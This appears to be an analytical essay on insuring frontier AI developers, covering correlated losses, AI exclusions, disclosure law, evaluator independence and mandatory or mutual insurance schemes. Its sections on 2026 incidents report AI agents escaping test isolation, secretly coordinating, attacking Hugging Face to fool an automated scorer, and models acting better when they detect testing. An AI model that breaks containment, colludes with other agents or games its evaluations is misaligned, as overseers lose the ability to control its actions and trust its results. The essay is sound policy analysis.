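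Past losses are a poor guide to future claims because there have been so few large ones. Suppose five frontier developers have each gone three years without an accident that would use up a $200 million policy. If each developer had a 1% chance of such an accident each year, the chance of no accidents across all five in that time would be 86%. If the annual chance were 10%, the chance of no accidents would still be about 21%. The record is compatible with both rates, yet expected claims are ten times higher at the 10% rate.

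The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo data cited by CSIS. But an insurer needs to know how much defendants end up paying, which a count of lawsuits doesn't measure.

Nuclear insurers offered cover without useful loss records, but their customers had to buy it and the government took on the largest losses. Frontier developers don't have to buy cover, and no government has agreed to take on their largest losses.

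A frontier model may also be replaced before a one-year policy runs out. Anthropic released at least four versions of its Opus model in 2026, from 4.7 to 5.5. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a policy for Opus 4.7 would not cover harm caused by its successor. If the policy instead covered every model released that year, the insurer would have to price systems that didn't exist yet. Anthropic has conceded that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and its insurer would have even less time to assess them.

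Some AI policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A literal reading of this exclusion could rule out every frontier model, since Anthropic says developers can't fully control any given output.

Insurers can't be sure when an AI developer has to pay for harm, because American courts have not settled the question. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shielded websites and social media companies from liability for what their users posted. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content. The Decoder reports that insurers also worry about juries awarding unprecedented sums against young technology companies.

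The price of cover depends heavily on how likely victims are to win in court, which is uncertain. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident for which a court could award $200 million, all of it insured. If the victims would have a 10% chance of winning, the insurer's expected claims are $400,000 a year, compared with $3.2 million if they would have an 80% chance. Legislators could also change these odds. Ball's proposal would block many such lawsuits, while the stricter liability that Trout favours would help victims win more of them.

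### When one model's failure causes a thousand claims

Thousands of businesses may build products on the same frontier model. If that model has a serious fault, they could all make claims at once. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic and says no insurer has yet priced it credibly.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use one model, and each business has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million. With $20 million available, it could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

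Now suppose that all the losses come from a fault in the model. In 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the other year all 1,000 businesses do. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available to pay them. If investors want a return of 8% a year for putting that money at risk, keeping it available costs $80 million a year, eight times the average claims.

| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
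|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer keeps ready | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Return to investors at 8% | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Premium per business, before other costs | $11,600 | $90,000 |

Each business would have to pay almost eight times as much to insure the same average loss. Many would go without cover, and the insurer might prefer to sell smaller policies or none.

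The mixture is probably less extreme in practice, but a small shared risk can be dangerous because it is easy to ignore. If a tenth of each business's risk comes from the model and the rest from its own mistakes, the $1 billion year happens about once every thousand years. An insurer that plans for losses expected once in 100 or 250 years could follow normal practice and set nothing aside for it.

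A fault in a widely used model could cause many claims at once. Hurricanes do too, but insurers can cover them by balancing the risk in one region against risks elsewhere, since a storm in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan. Insurers have less scope to do this with a widely used model, because companies in both countries may depend on it, and a single fault could lead to claims under cyber, professional and general liability policies.

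A policy sold to the developer has a fixed limit, which caps the insurer's loss on that policy. But the same insurer may also cover businesses that use the developer's model, and one bad fault would then cost it money on both the developer's policy and theirs. Insurers that have paid those businesses could also sue the developer to get their money back, which would make a claim on the developer's policy more likely. An insurer with many AI users among its customers therefore has a reason to keep the developer's limit low.

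CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental failure and argues that better information would make the other problems easier to repair. This is only partly true for simultaneous losses. The insurer in the example knows the probabilities perfectly and still has to charge $90,000. A good evaluation might find the fault before release, or show which customers could switch to another model in an emergency, but the insurer would still need to hold money for any shared failure that remained possible.

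### Why a test result isn't a price

Even for a single developer, an insurer would have to estimate four things before it could turn a test result into a premium: how well the test predicts behaviour in normal use, how often people will create the conditions for a failure, how much harm a failure will do, and how much of that harm the developer will have to pay for. Suppose the insurer can estimate each to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, but the combined estimate will typically be reliable only to within a factor of nine. If the insurer estimated expected claims at $2 million a year, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about $220,000 to $18 million.

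The two developers in the earlier example had expected claims of $2 million and $10 million a year. An insurer couldn't reliably tell them apart with an estimate this rough. This may be partly why the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re judged in June 2026 that current evaluations were unfit for underwriting.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in a draft of its prospectus, called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which people may not notice until after release. An insurer could raise its premium to allow for inflated test results, but it has little basis for deciding by how much.

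Insurers could use test results even before they can set prices from them. An insurer that doesn't know the exact probability of an accident might still refuse to cover a developer whose agents keep escaping from their test environments, or require the developer to make specific repairs. Nuclear insurers similarly used their engineers' ratings to add a surcharge to a premium they had set on other grounds.

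Access is the other difficulty. An outsider can test a closed model thoroughly only if the developer agrees, and an insurer offering $50 million has little to bargain with when its customer has billions in the bank. A thorough evaluation is also hard to justify for a small policy. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of using up a $50 million limit, expected claims are $500,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so the audit could cost more than the expected claims. Low limits therefore discourage insurers from paying for the evaluations that could give them reason to raise those limits.

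Some models are even harder to access because their developers or governments restrict who may use them. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Much of the specialist cover for AI comes from Munich Re in Germany and Lloyd's in London, so controls like these could stop the insurers most interested in AI from testing the models they most need to understand.

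### Permission to exclude AI, and actual exclusions

American insurers have been getting permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Many use standard wording from Verisk, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In general liability policies, CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, while CG 40 48 removes it only for harms such as defamation. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for harm caused by a company's products or finished work.

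By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a count that Bloomberg Law cites. The number of insurers is probably much smaller, because an insurer has to file separately in each state. A few dozen insurers filing nationwide could produce the average of about 48 filings per state. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests.

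An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a customer's policy. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's exclusions, but a spokesman for AIG said that the company adopts the standard forms automatically, so having them doesn't show that it plans to exclude AI. Marsh is trying to discourage insurers from adding the exclusions to policies. Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise its clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so.

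CSIS expects AI exclusions to become much more common when policies next come up for renewal. It may be right, but the number of filings isn't enough to establish it, because an insurer might file for an exclusion to remove AI cover from its riskiest customers, or to have the option if claims rise. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

A general liability exclusion for generative AI would hurt a frontier developer more than most of its customers. A restaurant that uses a chatbot for bookings would still have cover if a guest slipped on a wet floor. For a company whose main product is generative AI, the exclusion could remove most of the claims it is likely to face. Cyber insurance might not fill the gap, since it usually excludes injuries to people, according to an American broker quoted in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC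 report. If a family sued over a chatbot's part in a death, the developer might have no cover under either policy.

Exclusions may eventually lead to better cover. Insurers began excluding cyberattacks from ordinary policies before they built a separate market for them, and AI is following the same path, according to National Law Review. CSIS says the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. Insurers in that market could learn from a large number of claims because they had many thousands of potential customers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so insurers will have far fewer chances to correct their prices. Jaymin Kim, a specialist at Marsh, doubts that AI should be a separate class of insurance, because it mostly causes familiar kinds of harm by new means.

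### Do developers want more insurance?

Insurers might offer more cover if developers pressed harder for it, but large developers can pay for many losses themselves. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about 1.1% of that total. A $50 million policy would equal about 0.04%, so Anthropic could reasonably decide that it wasn't worth buying. OpenAI has considered using its investors' money to cover lawsuits, according to The Decoder.

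A developer can pay claims from its own cash only while it has enough. According to thezvi, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it held in June. The company could already have spent or committed its cash when a large claim arrives.

A developer could set money aside in a *captive*, an insurer that it owns. This would give victims a more dependable fund, and the captive could buy reinsurance against the largest losses. But a captive does little for independent evaluation, because the developer still bears the loss if the captive misjudges the risk. Only the reinsurer would have a separate stake in an accurate assessment.

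Even the richest developers may be judgment-proof for the worst harms, which weakens their demand for cover. Media reports put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, but that value depends on investors expecting large future profits. A catastrophe that led to enormous claims would probably also destroy those expectations, so the company couldn't sell shares to pay the claims.

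Lewin-Smith's claim that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover seems to contradict the idea that demand is weak. He has an interest in saying so, and he doesn't say what price they would pay. But he could be right about losses of a few billion dollars, where any unmet demand is probably strongest. A developer could survive such losses but would rather not pay for them in a bad year. It can cover smaller losses with its own cash, and insuring against losses that would bankrupt it does little for its shareholders.

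Developers have other reasons to buy insurance. Directors and officers can be sued personally, and they need protection most when the company can no longer pay to protect them. Insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted part of it. However, an insurer's willingness to cover the first $50 million of a loss is very little evidence about whether a $50 billion loss is likely.

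### Did the 2026 incidents change insurers' terms?

From July 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems during tests. The Wall Street Journal report presents these incidents as exposing the lack of insurance for AI. It gives no example of an insurer that changed its terms because of them, though insurers might have been expected to charge more, exclude agents or insist on outside evaluations.

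Most of the known exclusions came too early to be a response to the incidents. Verisk's forms came out in January, state commissioners had approved most of the large insurers' requests by April, and the count of 2,369 filings runs only to the middle of the year. Verisk's possible exclusion for AI agents is more likely to be a response, but the company hasn't publicly linked it to the incidents. The rising cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance could have causes other than the incidents, such as its plan to sell shares, since directors of public companies face more lawsuits from investors.

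Any effect may take time to appear because an insurer usually can't change a policy until it comes up for renewal, and many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January. The clearest sign of an effect would be an insurer asking developers for new evidence of containment at the next renewal, and charging more or refusing cover when it was missing. Insurers that excluded all agents would avoid the risk without learning which developers had fixed the problem.

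The incidents gave insurers useful evidence about how containment fails. They are much less informative about cost, unless they lead to claims that a court decides or the parties settle.

### Can evaluators insure themselves?

Evaluators might also want liability cover for negligent reports, like the cover accountants buy. It's unclear whether any evaluator has found a policy with a limit high enough to cover a serious accident at a frontier developer.

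Insuring an evaluator against negligence claims could cost a lot compared with the evaluator's fee. Suppose an evaluator charges $600,000 for an audit, with a 1-in-200 chance that a court later orders it to pay $50 million for negligence. Expected claims are $250,000, more than 40% of the fee, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. The evaluator would have to charge the developer more or accept a much lower limit on its cover. It could also try to limit its liability by contract, but the contract might not bind third parties who relied on its published findings.

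Insurers would face some of the same problems with evaluators as with developers. An evaluator that uses one flawed method for every client could falsely reassure several developers, and all of its reports might prove wrong at once. An exclusion for anything arising out of AI could also remove cover for the work the evaluator needed to insure. To judge how careful the evaluator was, the insurer might want to see evidence covered by the evaluator's confidentiality agreement with the developer.

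The protection that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors who act in good faith would make this cover cheaper, since the insurer would pay only when an auditor had been careless. The insurer would still have a reason to check that auditors followed established practice, but little reason to ask whether that practice was good enough.

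## Would developers tell an insurer the truth, and would the public learn it?

Even an insurer that hires its own evaluator has to get much of its information from the developer. Insurance law gives the developer a strong reason not to lie in its application, but a weaker one to volunteer bad news. The law rarely requires the insurer to tell the public what it finds out.

### What an applicant has to disclose

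American rules vary by state, but an insurer can generally *rescind* a policy, or cancel it from the start, if the applicant gave a false answer on a *material* point. An answer is material if the truth would have changed whether the insurer sold the policy or what it charged. The insurer returns the premium and pays no claims, even those unrelated to the false answer. In many states it doesn't have to prove that the applicant meant to deceive it. Applicants mostly have to disclose only what the insurer asks about, though they can also lose their cover for deliberately hiding something important.

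British law requires more from a business, which must make a *fair presentation of the risk* under the Insurance Act 2015. It must disclose every material circumstance that its senior managers or insurance staff know about, or that a reasonable search would reveal, or at least give enough information to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. This matters for AI because Lloyd's of London supplies much of the specialist cover, although American law may govern a policy sold to an American developer.

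Under British law, an insurer can void the policy and keep the premium if the company misled it deliberately or recklessly. If the omission was innocent or careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known. Suppose the riskier of the two developers in the earlier example carelessly left out a failed containment test, and paid $3.5 million for a policy that should have cost $11.5 million. It paid about 30% of the proper premium, so the insurer could pay only that share of the claim, or about $61 million of a $200 million loss.

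### How a false answer voided a policy

International Control Services (ICS) makes electronics in Decatur, Illinois, and had about 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022, its president signed an application for cyber insurance from Travelers, which stated that ICS used multi-factor authentication for administrative access to its systems. Travelers sold ICS a policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, and cover began in April.

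Hackers attacked ICS with ransomware in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its server or anything else. Travelers sued in July and said it would never have sold ICS the policy if it had known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

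Seven weeks later, ICS agreed to rescind the policy. Insurance Journal reports that the settlement left no person or entity covered for past or future claims. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the answer was false or whether it was material.

Travelers found the problem only after it had a claim to pay. An insurer that can rescind has less reason to check beforehand. In the earlier example, an insurer that mistook the riskier developer for the safer one lost $7 million a year on average. If it could rescind whenever a large claim exposed a false answer, it would avoid most of that loss and have much less reason to spend $500,000 on an evaluation. But rescission doesn't protect the insurer against a danger the developer didn't know about, which is common in frontier AI. Rescission also means that the victims of an accident can recover only from the developer's own money.

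### Why an honest developer might still say less

Insurers have begun to ask AI companies for bias testing records, evaluation results and *model cards*, which describe a model's abilities and limits. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, a 2026 interview, David Halbreich discusses what happens when a policy incorporates such answers. A statement about governance can then become a *warranty*, a promise that lets the insurer refuse to pay if it turns out to be untrue. (The 2015 Act stopped British insurers from turning a whole application into warranties with a single clause.)

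Halbreich, a Reed Smith partner who represents policyholders, advises them to negotiate wording under which a misstatement counts only if it was material and somebody knew it was wrong. He also wants the policy to bar the insurer from rescinding all the cover because of a misstatement in the application. He points out that a risk manager can more easily vouch that a company has internal policies than that its staff follow them.

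This is sensible advice for a company, but it reduces what the insurer learns. A developer could truthfully say that it has a rule for isolating agents during tests, even if its engineers often switch the isolation off. If the risk manager vouches only for what she personally knows, the engineers' knowledge doesn't make her statement false. The developer would then have some reason to keep her uninformed.

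Halbreich suggests pairing such a statement with an account of how problems reach the risk manager. He also recommends asking every product team, several months before renewal, what it runs and what it plans to release. The company could learn something about its own risks from the answers, even if the insurer sees only a summary.

Harsher penalties wouldn't solve this, because developers would give vaguer answers. An insurer can do better by relying less on statements. For example, an evaluator who can read the logs of the last hundred tests can check whether isolation was on without a signed statement from the risk manager.

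### Can sharing an evaluation hurt a developer in court?

A developer may also worry about who else will read what it gives the insurer. Showing an insurer a privileged report may forfeit the legal protection that keeps the report from people suing the company, as it may with reports on cyberattacks. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a guide by the law firm Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick, warns that sharing a report with regulators or law enforcement carries the same risk, and that disclosing one report can expose related documents.

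Of the two main protections, attorney-client privilege is easier to lose. A company usually loses it by showing a document to an outsider who doesn't share its legal interest. It generally loses work-product immunity only by giving the document to an opponent, or by making it likely that an opponent will get it. Insurers are hard to classify because the same insurer might defend the developer in one lawsuit and dispute the developer's claim in another.

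Suppose a developer's lawyers have a privileged report on a serious containment failure. In this invented example, the developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit, and the report would raise the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If sharing the report with the insurer meant that the victims would get it too, the developer's expected damages would rise by $5 million a year.

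With a $50 million policy, the developer would bear $4.5 million of that increase. The insurer's expected claims before the report were $1 million a year, so the whole premium might be $1.5 million. Even free insurance wouldn't make sharing the report worthwhile for the developer. A larger policy would allow a bigger discount and shift more of the extra damages to the insurer, but then the insurer would also have a reason not to want the report circulated.

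The guide concerns cyber incidents. This problem is smaller for routine AI evaluations, which privilege probably doesn't cover. But sharing the results creates a record of when the developer and its insurer learned about a danger, and a victim's lawyer might find that record useful.

Privilege protects lawyers' communications and analysis, but not the underlying facts. An insurer could therefore ask for logs and raw test results, and have its own evaluator interpret them. This would cost more than reading the developer's report, and the developer would still have to agree to it.

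### What insurers tell regulators

Insurers have little reason to publish what they learn about a developer, but American regulators require some disclosure. In most states, insurers selling ordinary commercial policies file their *forms*, which contain the policy wording, and their *rates*, which include the rules for calculating premiums. Many of these filings are public, which made it possible to count the 2,369 that sought to exclude generative AI.

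A rate filing might show that an insurer charges 25% more if an agent fails a containment test, but it wouldn't normally name the customers that paid the surcharge or include their evaluations. Insurers can often keep parts of their pricing models confidential as trade secrets. Many states also relax the filing rules for policies sold to large commercial customers.

*Surplus lines* insurers, which take risks that ordinary insurers turn down, are generally exempt from filing rates and forms. Lloyd's does much of its American business this way. A frontier developer could therefore buy a large policy that leaves almost no trace in the filings.

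Weil cites rate and form filings as a precedent for making insurers disclose their risk assessments, and calls such disclosure "standard practice for insurance regulation". The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because filings describe how an insurer treats customers in general, while he wants insurers to disclose their judgments of particular companies.

### Who can edit an evaluator's report?

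Evaluators publish more than insurers do, but usually on terms that the developer has agreed to. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its 2025 report on GPT-5, and noted that no other report on its website had required such approval. Within about a year, METR needed OpenAI's approval again for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's Sato said the cuts to the GPT-5 report were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said they didn't affect the conclusions or the tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

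OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, published in November 2025, explains the company's terms for outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing site Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep proprietary or risky information from getting out, and never ties payment to the result. This right of review is narrower than a right to change a verdict. But a sentence about a weak safeguard could be both risky information and the main finding, and OpenAI would decide whether it could be published.

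Under Anthropic's policy, an independent third party reviews the company's risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This check is weakened because Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant enough to need review. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator.

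Readers may not know that an evaluation took place. METR classifies information about its funding, non-public access and relationships with AI companies by sensitivity. It may have tested a model even if it has published nothing about it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face, gives the most detailed public account of an evaluator's terms. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

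Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the one on whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. An insurer deciding whether to renew a policy would want to know most of these things.

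Within those limits, METR found a way to check whether OpenAI was showing it enough. After two visits, it had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could find the senders of only three of those 15 in its transcripts. It warned in its draft that it might be missing important events.

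OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced only 25% of them. It then invited METR back to see almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, and METR traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them. An evaluator can use this method wherever two sets of records should match, although here OpenAI supplied both sets.

Other gaps remained. METR couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The three people had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

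OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It gave four rounds of feedback between 2 and 24 August, and METR corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis and tone. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. METR published its report on the same day that OpenAI released its own account, which the investigators had not seen in advance (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

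In a footnote, METR wrote that it was "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this had influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its main claims. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to preserve its relationship with a developer even when the developer isn't paying it.

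In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut material, withdraw free access and leave METR out of the next investigation. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. The report contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI, so the power to redact didn't stop bad news from coming out. The narrow scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did.

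An insurer with enough bargaining power could have insisted on asking the excluded questions, but it would probably have kept the answers to itself and might have asked too late. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If a developer in that position had renewed its insurance in January, it would often have had no duty to mention the boards until the next renewal, unless the policy required earlier notice.

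### Which disclosure rules would help?

Mandatory incident reporting would take some of these choices away from developers. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law could also set the scope in advance, so that a developer couldn't narrow it after an incident.

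What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. As enacted in 2025, California's law on frontier AI requires them to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. METR found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, so it isn't clear that this clause would apply either.

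Weil's proposal that insurers disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones would work better for facts than for forecasts. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1% and an accident happens, that doesn't show the estimate was false. A court could more easily decide whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and reported the failures. A duty to disclose could also discourage insurers from investigating too closely, and rivals could use a published assessment without paying for their own. Delaying publication until the policy has begun would protect the insurer from rivals for that year, but not at the next renewal.

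Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of these problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would report to federal overseers, and insurers could do the same. Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick warn that sharing privileged material with a federal agency can forfeit its protection, but Congress already lets banks show privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from everyone else. A similar rule for AI could cover reports to insurers too. The public would still have to trust the regulator to act on what it read. The regulator in Gujarat did so mainly against the dirtiest plants.

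Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its application or hides from its evaluator. In 2024, Sam Altman said OpenAI had cancelled terms that stopped current and former staff from criticising the company, and had given up its unused right to take back equity they had already earned (*OpenAI open to federal safety testing*). A company could bring back terms it gave up voluntarily, so legal protection would be more dependable.

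A law that protected only reports to the government might not protect an engineer who told the insurer that the developer's application was false. Legislators could extend the protection to developers' staff who report to insurers or evaluators. They could also protect evaluators' employees, some of whom have seen material that the developer removed from the published report.

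## How would compulsory or mutual insurance work, and would it reach catastrophes?

A frontier developer that dislikes an insurer's questions can go without insurance. Weil and Trout both want legislators to make insurance compulsory, but Weil's mandate would cover the harms that private insurers can afford to pay for, while Trout's would cover only catastrophes and apply only to the few companies at the frontier.

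### Weil's mandate, step by step

In Weil's plan, the government first sets the minimum cover a developer must carry, which could vary with the circumstances, and checks that insurers have enough money to pay claims. The developer then has to find an insurer willing to sell it that much cover.

The insurer then hires evaluators and bases the premium on their findings, the computing power used to train the developer's models, and how widely the developer deploys them. The insurer charges more when there is little evidence. Weil compares this surcharge to a tax on opacity, because a developer can reduce it by making its systems easier to evaluate.

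The policy can also set rules for the developer. For example, an insurer might require a developer to isolate its agents during tests, and cancel its cover if it doesn't repair a fault. Insurers can already set such rules, but under a mandate the developer couldn't avoid them by going uninsured. It could still look for a more lenient insurer, as cyber insurance customers did.

Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company, so a new model wouldn't fall outside it. Workers' compensation insurers similarly set a premium from an employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year. An AI insurer would reassess the developer before the year ended if it began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights, or built a model with abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

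Weil says that the government could run this scheme without any expertise in AI, but that seems doubtful because someone has to choose the minimum cover. In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wrote that regulators would need to estimate the most harm each system is likely to cause, and that this would probably require better evaluations than we have. A regulator could avoid making these estimates by setting the same minimum for every frontier developer, but then a developer with an unusually dangerous model would need no more cover than the others.

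The mandate also needs strong liability law, since a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution. If the industry's standard tests are weak, a developer that ran them may owe nothing, and its insurer has little reason to pay for better ones.

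Weil would have courts apply *strict liability* to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under this rule, the person responsible for the harm pays even if they took reasonable care. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models.

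Weil concedes that for the most extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and this remains true under strict liability. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay a claim of that size, so Weil would leave such risks to public oversight.

### Why Trout prefers a narrow mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate could leave developers fully insured on paper without anyone examining the worst dangers. He imagines a law that requires many AI companies and their business customers to carry about $100 million of cover for harms of all kinds. The law would accept any insurer and let insurers exclude whatever they like.

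He expects several insurers to compete on price and put little work into modelling the risk. They would exclude biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. The richest companies would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers. Because the cover would be spread over so many small policies, a thorough assessment of any one customer would rarely be worth the cost.

Weil's plan avoids some of these problems because it applies to frontier developers and calls for insurers with enough capital. But he doesn't say how much cover he would require, whether insurers could exclude the worst harms, or whether a captive insurer would meet the requirement.

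Under Trout's design, only frontier developers would have to buy cover for catastrophes named in the law, with a limit of at least $2 billion. Insurers couldn't exclude weapons, infrastructure failures or harm from the widespread use of AI agents. Captive insurers and those with weak credit ratings couldn't provide the cover.

The difficulty is finding anyone to sell these policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

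He therefore proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If they don't, he wants the government to force insurance companies to cover them through a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share one risk. The nuclear industry has both a mutual, NEIL, and a joint insurer, ANI.

Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and pay for safety research that helps them all, and because it could borrow their engineers. He reports that scholars agree mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at preventing losses.

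Most mutuals have many more members, though. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance per year of a $2 billion loss. Claims would average $120 million a year, and premiums at that level would take almost 17 years to cover one full claim. The developers would have to contribute a lot of capital at the start or buy reinsurance, possibly from the same companies that refused to insure them.

The members might also want a lenient inspector. Trout points out that no single policyholder would control the mutual's board, which protects the mutual against one reckless member but doesn't help much if all six would rather not hear that their methods are unsafe. A joint underwriting association doesn't have this incentive to be lenient because outside insurers own it, but developers might tell it less. Trout's ranking of the two is reasonable for preventing accidents, but it's less clear which would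 assess risk more candidly.

Either insurer would probably be the only one in its market, so developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one. But Trout warns that if the law still requires proof of negligence, the insurer may not want the industry's usual standard to rise. Courts judge negligence largely by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by making every member meet that standard. Strict liability would remove this reason to keep the standard low.

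### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an American reactor accident into layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives figures for July 2025.

The owner of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. Only the American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pool sells it, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year per site. ANI describes the $500 million as a lifetime total, so a second accident at the same site wouldn't bring another $500 million of coverage.

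If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, including those not involved. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total across 95 reactors. A court can add up to 5% if the money looks likely to run out, which brings the total for both layers to a little over $16 billion.

Operators can pay their share over several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum payment at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so paying the full share would take more than six years. This protects the operators' finances but may delay compensation to victims.

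The Price-Anderson Act caps what operators owe at $16 billion. Congress has committed to considering further relief beyond that, but the act doesn't say where the money would come from. Today the act doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the largest accidents, though people often describe it as a government backstop.

When the Three Mile Island accident happened, insurers had $140 million available. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the other operators owed nothing and the shared layer wasn't tested.

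### An AI version

According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by an industry coalition led by AIUC outlines a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

If private insurers provided $1 billion of cover and six developers each promised up to $2 billion for an accident at any of them, the scheme could pay up to $13 billion.

| Harm | Private insurers pay | Each of the six developers pays | Left unpaid |
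|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $87 billion |
| $16 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $15.99 trillion |

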